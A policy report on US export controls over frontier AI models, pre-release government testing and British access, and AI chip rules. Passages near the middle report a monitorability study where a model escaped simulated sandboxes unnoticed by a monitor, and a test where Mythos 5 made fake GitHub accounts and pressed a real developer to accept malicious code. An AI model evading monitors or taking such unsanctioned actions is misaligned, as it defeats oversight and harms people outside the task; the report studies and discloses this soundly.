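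Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. He also restricted the "models" as a whole, which the department had never done before. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word was already there in 1996, long before models of this kind existed.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have qualified for an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument looks weak for Fable 5, because the public could use the model but nobody outside the company had a copy. The exception makes more sense for open-weight models.

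Export controls on the weights would have done little in June, because customers never received the weights. Rozenshtein observes that they would mainly have affected foreign employees who handle the weights, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

### Is an answer an export?

For everyone else, the order worked only if using the model counted as receiving it. The difficulty, as Andrew Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that users abroad get access to a capability but not possession of the technology.

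A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Fable 5 users see none of the model's weights, source code or design. Alasdair Phillips-Robins concluded in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (2026) that there was no export for the letter to restrict.

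The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken a similar position on cloud services for years. In its first opinion on the subject, BIS (2009) told an unnamed company that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider sent the customer no product, software or technology. The provider also didn't have to ask customers their nationality.

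However, sending controlled software to the customer would be an export. Even a service that involved no such transfer needed a licence if the provider knew it would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

The second opinion, in 2011, concerned cloud providers' foreign IT staff. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) said BIS had covered only a narrow range of situations and put the burden of compliance on the customer. The opinion doesn't help Anthropic much with its own foreign engineers, who work on the company's technology rather than a customer's.

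The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with the products most like an AI model, programs that people use on the seller's server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, even where the users were foreign governments and the software was a restricted kind of encryption. But it added, without elaborating, that "there may be export of technology in this context".

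The government could use that remark to argue that AI models are different. In the cases BIS considered, customers mostly sent in their own data and got it back processed, while a frontier model can give them knowledge they never had, such as how to break into a particular system. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. So the opinions don't settle the matter for AI, but they do show how BIS had understood remote access until June 2026. They were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June.

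A foreign developer can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The government could therefore argue that access to a model gradually gives away its technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, the translated version of a programmer's source code that a computer runs. A skilled person can work back from object code to something like the source, but the rule on deemed exports still excludes object code. If the possibility of recovering the source doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers one.

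A single prompt from a tester in London does not transfer any of a model's abilities, though millions of systematic queries from one company arguably might transfer some. The risk of distillation is a better argument for limiting suspicious customers' access than for banning every foreigner.

### The best case for the government

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote about the order three days after it was issued, when its full text was not yet public. He thought its legal basis was at least plausible. The most promising version of his argument doesn't require the model itself to have been transferred.

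Export regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and information necessary to develop or use them can count as technology. If Fable 5 writes a working attack for a user in another country, that answer may be controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it. Anthropic can't know in advance which prompts will produce such answers, so if its filters don't reliably catch them, the government might be justified in requiring a licence for all foreign access as a precaution.

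Part of the Harvard Law Review reply is that Lutnick restricted the two models and mentioned neither individual answers nor the controlled items those answers might help someone build. An answer that a model has not yet generated is also, at most, potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

Rozenshtein makes the last step depend on the facts, and he doubts that remote use is an export at all. A blanket ban needs evidence that the filters were failing badly enough to matter. The public evidence suggests they were not. It consists of a narrow jailbreak, flaws that other models also found, and a favourable report on the safeguards from the US Center. The government may have had classified evidence that it didn't share. Without such evidence, the argument is much stronger for a control on particular dangerous answers than for one on every prompt.

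### Other ways to control a model

The Biden administration had openly tried to control model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for limiting chip exports, gave weights their own category on the control list, 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown and Reddie describe it as unenforced. The rule covered weights but not the use of a model over the internet. The Trump administration's letter to Anthropic therefore went further, for two models, than the rule it had rejected.

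Congress could change the law on access. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. It was still pending at the end of June. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have this power. The bill supports that reading but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims. The bill would also cover access only to controlled items, so BIS would still have to show that a given model was one.

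BIS could also use 0Y521, a holding category for items that don't yet have a place on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds there, so that every developer would know which models concern the government. The June letter, by contrast, was secret and focused on a single company. The thresholds would establish which models are controlled items, but it would still be uncertain whether an answer sent over the internet is an export.

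Sanctions law reaches services more easily than export control law does, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, which protects informational materials. The president's existing emergency order on foreign threats to information technology is no better suited, because it targets risky imports.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

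On 23 June Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government over the export curbs in a federal court in Washington, which could decide some of these questions. Legion is a US company that makes litigation software, and it has Canadian developers who work from Canada. It said that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

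Legion asked the court to strike down the order and stop the government enforcing it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that the order restricted informational materials. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he feared the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

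The order was lifted a week later. Emily Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, so the case produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

Kessler seemed confident of his powers. A member of the House committee asked him how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme, which the president had set up by executive order on 2 June. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

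## Who gets to test a new American model before its release?

Since June 2026 the US government has had a formal way to access the most capable American models before anyone else outside the companies that make them. The scheme is officially voluntary, though developers have reason to doubt that they could refuse. Britain has also tested several of these models before release. But in September it did not test one of Anthropic's models before release, and the White House asked two developers to delay Britain's access to others. There is no public record of Canada testing any of these models.

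### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the first export control letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for letting the government examine models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Hacking ability is the order's only criterion, so it would not cover a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking.

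Three departments share responsibility: the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, home of both the US Center and BIS, has only a consulting role. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises doubts about this arrangement because CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader, and because the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI.

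Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners. News reports often simplified this timing. For example, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) described a review 30 days before full public release.

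The difference affects whether and when a foreign tester can start work. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, plans to give it to some banks and hospitals on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. The US government could start testing on 1 April. If the UK Institute counts as a trusted partner, it could start on 1 May, a month before the public launch. If it doesn't, its access would depend on what the developer is willing to arrange separately.

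An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump shelved it in May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that a federal review could slow them down and help China. According to Gizmodo, Sacks also passed on fears that a voluntary scheme would become mandatory. The Brennan Center notes that he dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. The final order includes a disclaimer, section 3(c), that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models.

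### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August and went through it with the companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended and agreed to it. The administration has not published the framework. It isn't classified, but a White House official quoted by The Next Web said that was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone.

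Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to the reporters behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework:

- covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either;
- leaves out open-weight models, and does not restrict them once they are out;
- limits which employees can use a model during the review, and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs;
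- gives the review to officials from several parts of the administration instead of a single office.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release. Testing these versions is a good way to check safeguards, but it happens too late to catch problems in the company's own use of the model.

Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry in the industry that secrecy about the framework will keep firms outside the briefings from volunteering for a review they know little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear whether any allied government could be a trusted partner. British officials didn't answer repeated requests for comment.

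### Is it a licence?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. Its main evidence is the June letters to Anthropic and the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After it showed the government the model and its launch plans, the government asked for a smaller start, so OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available quickly. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the first users as vetted by the government and warns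 that limiting access this way could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

The administration replies that the scheme is voluntary and that the order rules out licensing. That is accurate, but the disclaimer in section 3(c) covers only what that section authorises, and BIS's power to restrict exports comes from elsewhere. A developer also could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, because section 5(c) gives nobody rights against the government. In testimony to Congress, the head of BIS has since reminded companies that he has tools to limit a model's distribution.

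GPT-5.6 is only one case, and it came two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market and more than a month before the framework was ready. OpenAI agreed to the request, so outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had refused. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's model in much the same way, but it objects more strongly to the lack of rules. The Brennan Center asked in June what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the tests were finished, or if the testers and the developer disagreed about a fix. The order covers neither situation.

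The system now looks close to licensing for the largest developers, because they behave as though they need the administration's consent to launch a top model. But it lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include. It may also be getting less voluntary. On 9 October, according to The Straits Times, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

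### Britain loses a model, then regains access

Britain's access depends on its own voluntary arrangements with developers. The government seldom discusses these arrangements, though some cases of pre-release access have become public. When an MP asked in January which companies had provided their latest models before release, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to give a running commentary (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

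| Model | Released in 2026 | Did the UK Institute have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes, with safeguards off |

In June a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the Institute, the first time the company had left the Institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release just the previous week.

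Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to add foreign partners. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to keep the Institute out. They had no confirmation at the time, and feared this was the start of a trend, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

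On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint.

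That last claim is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when the UK Institute helped test Fable 5 before launch and a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release. The case of GPT-6 Astra is easier to reconcile with the claim, because the reported request was to wait, and American testers may have finished with Astra early enough for the British to examine it before launch.

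It is also unclear how many models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked it to three released on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. British ministers never confirmed that the Institute had lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1.

The news came at a bad time for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. He was at the United Nations General Assembly in New York that week, promoting the Institute as a leader in AI safety and calling for a single set of global principles. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

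The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain had kept its pre-release access, and credited talks with the US government and the companies, including a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland. The White House did not immediately comment, so most of what is public about the deal comes from Britain. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

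The Institute has had substantial access since then. On 2 December it published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easily monitoring software can catch a misbehaving AI agent, based on the Institute's pre-release tests since May. One of the models tested was a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) explains in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

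Researchers asked the models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions. In the least protected environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. Including them, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The researchers also tested a newer model, code-named Derwent, but did not say who made it.

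The government told MPs on 3 December, in the written exchange *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that the Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment. Neither government has disclosed how long the Institute had with Mythos 5.2, whether American officials examined it first, or whether the Institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

### Canada waits for the findings

No developer or government has publicly reported that the Canadian Institute tested an American model before release. According to a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Anthropic told the UK Institute that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at launch, so the Canadian Institute did not have it. Canada may have had private access to other models, since governments don't publish full lists, but this is less likely because it analysed results in the international network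 and ran no recorded tests there.

Britain offers developers an institute with a far larger budget than Canada's and three years' experience of testing their unreleased models. So the September request threatened an arrangement that Britain already had, while Canada had no known equivalent yet.

Britain is probably Canada's most realistic source of early warning. After the UK Institute evaluated Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, and named Canada, France and Germany as partners on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The agreement that Britain and Canada renewed in October provides for sharing such information. But a warning would be less useful than access to the model, because Canadian officials couldn't use a British report to search their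 own systems for flaws. A developer's confidentiality terms might also limit what Britain could share.

### Should the Americans go first?

A model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to defenders only until attackers have something similar. The June order therefore also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws and release the most urgent patches first. If American agencies get the model a month before anyone else, they can use that time to fix some of their weakest systems.

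This is a good argument for delaying the public release, but a weaker one for delaying British access. The two countries use much of the same commercial software, so a patch for a common product protects both. Each also has its own systems, which it has to check itself. Narayan said in October that two British government pilots using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities. Keeping the model from the UK Institute makes American systems safer only if the Institute might leak or misuse it.

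The case for going first therefore depends mainly on secrecy. Every organisation with access is another target for thieves and another possible source of leaks. API access keeps the weights out of reach, but it doesn't protect the findings or prevent accidents during tests.

The UK Institute had an accident of that kind in July while testing seven models on simulated corporate networks, with the developers' filters switched off for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created fake accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub and pressed a real developer to accept malicious code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The developer refused, and the Institute shut the tests down about an hour after a security alert.

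The Institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and has since promised tighter limits and real-time monitoring. American officials could reasonably ask about those precautions before letting it test a stronger model. But Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents that summer. The problem was therefore not limited to foreign testers, and the official who spoke to Politico didn't cite the Institute's incident as a reason.

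The Americans also lose out when the British have to wait, because the UK Institute's tests have caught large changes late in a model's development. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A developer that learns this before launch can still strengthen its safeguards. If the British start only when the Americans have finished, they may have just a few days or no time at all to test the model before launch.

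According to Narayan, the British government has cut the time it takes to fix weaknesses found by its central monitoring service from 50 days to eight. If a warning arrived 30 days late, the government could miss the chance to complete several rounds of repairs.

The June shutdown had already damaged allied trust, though that damage is harder to measure. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* quotes Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund as saying that recent events had undermined the trust on which many technological dependencies rested. According to the Financial Times report, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean for Britain. The British government is also spending £1.6 billion on domestic AI companies and hardware, but this won't produce a replacement for the leading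 American models soon.

A short American head start is defensible for a model that can find many serious flaws, if Britain still has enough time to run its own tests before the launch. Testing at the same time would be better where the developer can support it, and the two institutes worked that way in 2024. The September request had no publicly known deadline, which made it harder to defend than a fixed wait of a week or two.

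### Why Britain can't insist

The UK Institute has no legal right to see a model. When the government was asked in July 2025 whether the Institute would get statutory powers, it replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). That approach doesn't give anyone access to a model that is not yet in use.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the missing power as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The MPs praised the Institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, or action when the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

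Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic have told the same committee that they would respond to a British warning. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI said it could halt the training or release of a model it controlled, and that Anthropic promised to withdraw a model if a British agency produced convincing evidence of danger. The Institute would usually need access to the model to get that evidence, and the companies decide whether to grant it.

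The committee has run into the same problem. It asked Anthropic for the full text of a report by METR, an independent evaluation group, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, refused, saying the redacted parts were commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

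Parliament could make testing by the Institute a condition of offering a frontier model in Britain. For models meant for general sale, that would give the Institute bargaining power, since developers want British customers. The condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering in Britain. If the US government told a company to withhold a model, a British law could delay the British launch but couldn't make the company hand the model over.

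## How do controls on AI chips work, and how well do they hold?

The United States restricts AI chip exports to China based on the chips' speed, and since November 2026 it has also restricted large-scale rental of those chips in other countries. The controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power, but they have also had serious gaps. By one estimate, chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad supplied nearly half of China's AI computing power in 2026.

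### Why control chips?

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips at once, and they need more chips to answer users' questions. Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical goods that buyers can't copy the way they could copy a model's weights, and because only a few companies make good ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

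BIS gave China's military modernisation as the main reason for its first large package of chip controls, introduced in October 2022. The aim has since widened. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the text of the November 2026 rule refers to undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

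The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS uses it to claim authority over chips that never enter the United States, such as those shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian warehouse. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls this a "pretty long reach for jurisdiction", but chipmakers comply because they depend on American tools and customers.

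### How BIS measures a chip

The October 2022 rule covered chips that could both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best products but had slower connections, so they fell outside the rule. A year later BIS dropped the connection speed test and relied on two other measures, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

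The main one is total processing performance (TPP). BIS takes the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, doubles it because each step is two operations, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The main limit since 2023 has been a TPP of 4,800.

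The second measure in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops a company from getting round the limit by selling many small, efficient chips instead of one large one. The rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, because buyers could ship chips on to China from elsewhere.

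In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and to more chipmaking equipment. The memory controls matter for China's own chip production because a fast processor without fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

### The Diffusion Rule and the reversals

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to manage the supply of AI chips worldwide. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain and Canada, could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise by meeting security standards or making a deal with Washington. Countries under a US arms embargo could not buy advanced chips at all. Small orders were exempt, and any one customer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total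 processing performance) a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is equivalent to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips.

After dropping the rule in May 2025, the Trump administration took 18 months to issue a replacement. Meanwhile, companies built data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours and rented the chips to Chinese customers over the internet.

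Policy on direct sales to China was even less steady. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 limit for chips of its density. BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. In July the administration relented, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

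In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously applied a presumption of denial to applications for chips of this class, but would now consider each one on its merits.

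The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that American buyers won't face shortages, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users. The most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, remained off limits.

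### The remote access rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a 132-page interim final rule, a type that takes effect before public comment. It came into force three days later. Unusually, BIS (2026) said that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. The week before the rule's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

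The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into an equivalent amount of hardware.

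| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Suppose a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor rents 700 H100s to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company and 100 to a Japanese firm that is training a model for a different Chinese company. The 700 chips count because BIS looks at where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the other 100 count because the Japanese firm is using them for a Chinese company. All 800 add up to about 12.7 million TPP, and anyone who knows this needs a licence before supplying more chips to the centre.

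The operator could not avoid the limit by moving the Japanese firm's 100 chips to a second building and running the two sites as one system, because BIS adds up the computing at "linked data centres" that share work or resources. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. But the rule doesn't clearly require adding up computing that a Chinese company rents from several unconnected operators. A developer could perhaps rent several clusters below the limit for small experiments or for answering users' questions, though training one very large model across them would be hard.

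Sellers must find out who the data centre's customers are by obtaining the centre's own customer checks, including checks on who owns or controls each customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if the centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS will presume the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt.

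The rule also covers chips a centre already has. If the Johor operator bought its chips for local customers and later used them to serve Chinese customers, BIS would treat the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the operator took no part in the original import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

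Operators that were already over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS says it will judge each application individually but has published no criteria. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't said what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. That raises the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in these five countries, provided the exporter reports the sales every month, according to National Law Review (2026). They are not exempt from the limit on renting to Chinese customers. BIS has also said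 it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

A third part of the rule concerns chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. It removes some of the ways a foreign factory could certify that a chip was not a restricted AI chip. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers too, because Israel is outside the groups of countries whose designers can qualify as "authorised".

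### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold is small by the standards of frontier AI. Dividing it by 16 gives the speed of the whole cluster on 16-bit numbers, whatever type of chip it contains:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second

Chips never run at full speed throughout a training run, because they have to wait for data and for each other. Assume that they manage 40%, a typical figure for a well-run cluster, and that they run without a break for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

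7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using 8-bit numbers for all the arithmetic could double the total. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. A cluster at the threshold would need about four years to perform that many. Developers rarely publish figures for their newest models, but outside estimates for the largest models of 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 200 times what the cluster could do in 90 days.

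A developer can still train a useful model within the limit. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s could supply that much chip time in about five months. V3 was the base for the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, but it would be far from the frontier today.

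### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently still rent thousands of chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that BIS will clarify this. There is a case for leaving the rule unchanged, since American officials can inspect a centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but the Chinese customer would still get the computing power.

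An exception also covers systems used only to recommend products or content, such as the one that chooses the next video on TikTok. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks that company is probably ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which also builds frontier models. Inspectors would have to establish that a cluster was only ranking videos and not also training a model.

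The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order against Anthropic's models, because chips are clearly controlled items. But it departs from BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services, and the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. A court might not accept that an operator "transfers" a chip by changing customers, because the operator has not moved the chip or handed it to anyone.

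BIS also says that a rental has needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company buys the chips or uses more than half of the data centre's computing. Many operators had believed such deals were legal. The bureau's claims about past deals could expose companies to penalties, though Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable".

### Britain, Canada and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Britain and Canada have their own export lists, but neither country has built a system like the American one for AI chips. Both lists draw heavily on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, including the United States but not China, that since 1996 has agreed on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member writes the agreed items into its own law and decides which licences to grant.

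Every change to the Wassenaar lists needs the consent of all members, including Russia. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, this has made it very hard to add technologies that the Western members want to control. Several of them have instead agreed informally on new items and added them to their national lists. Britain did this in April 2024 and Canada in July 2024, with controls on quantum computers, some advanced semiconductor equipment and the technology for a new type of transistor.

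These additions mostly cover what is needed to make advanced chips, and they did not include a general limit on finished AI chips like the American threshold of 4,800 TPP. Britain can also require a licence for unlisted goods meant for military use in China, but that power doesn't cover ordinary sales to a Chinese internet company.

American law fills much of the gap. The American rule applies to chips anywhere outside the United States, and a British company that rented 800 H100s to the London office of a Chinese developer would be over the threshold. BIS could penalise the company or cut off its supply of chips even if British law allowed the deal.

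Britain and Canada are otherwise well placed to buy advanced chips. Canada has long had the most favourable treatment in American licensing, and most civilian and dual-use goods cross the border without a licence. Neither country is among the roughly 45 where advanced chips need a licence regardless of the buyer, and the end of the Diffusion Rule did not change that. Late in the year, the apparent attack on Canada's own online export control system affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, Global News reported.

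### How chips reach Chinese developers

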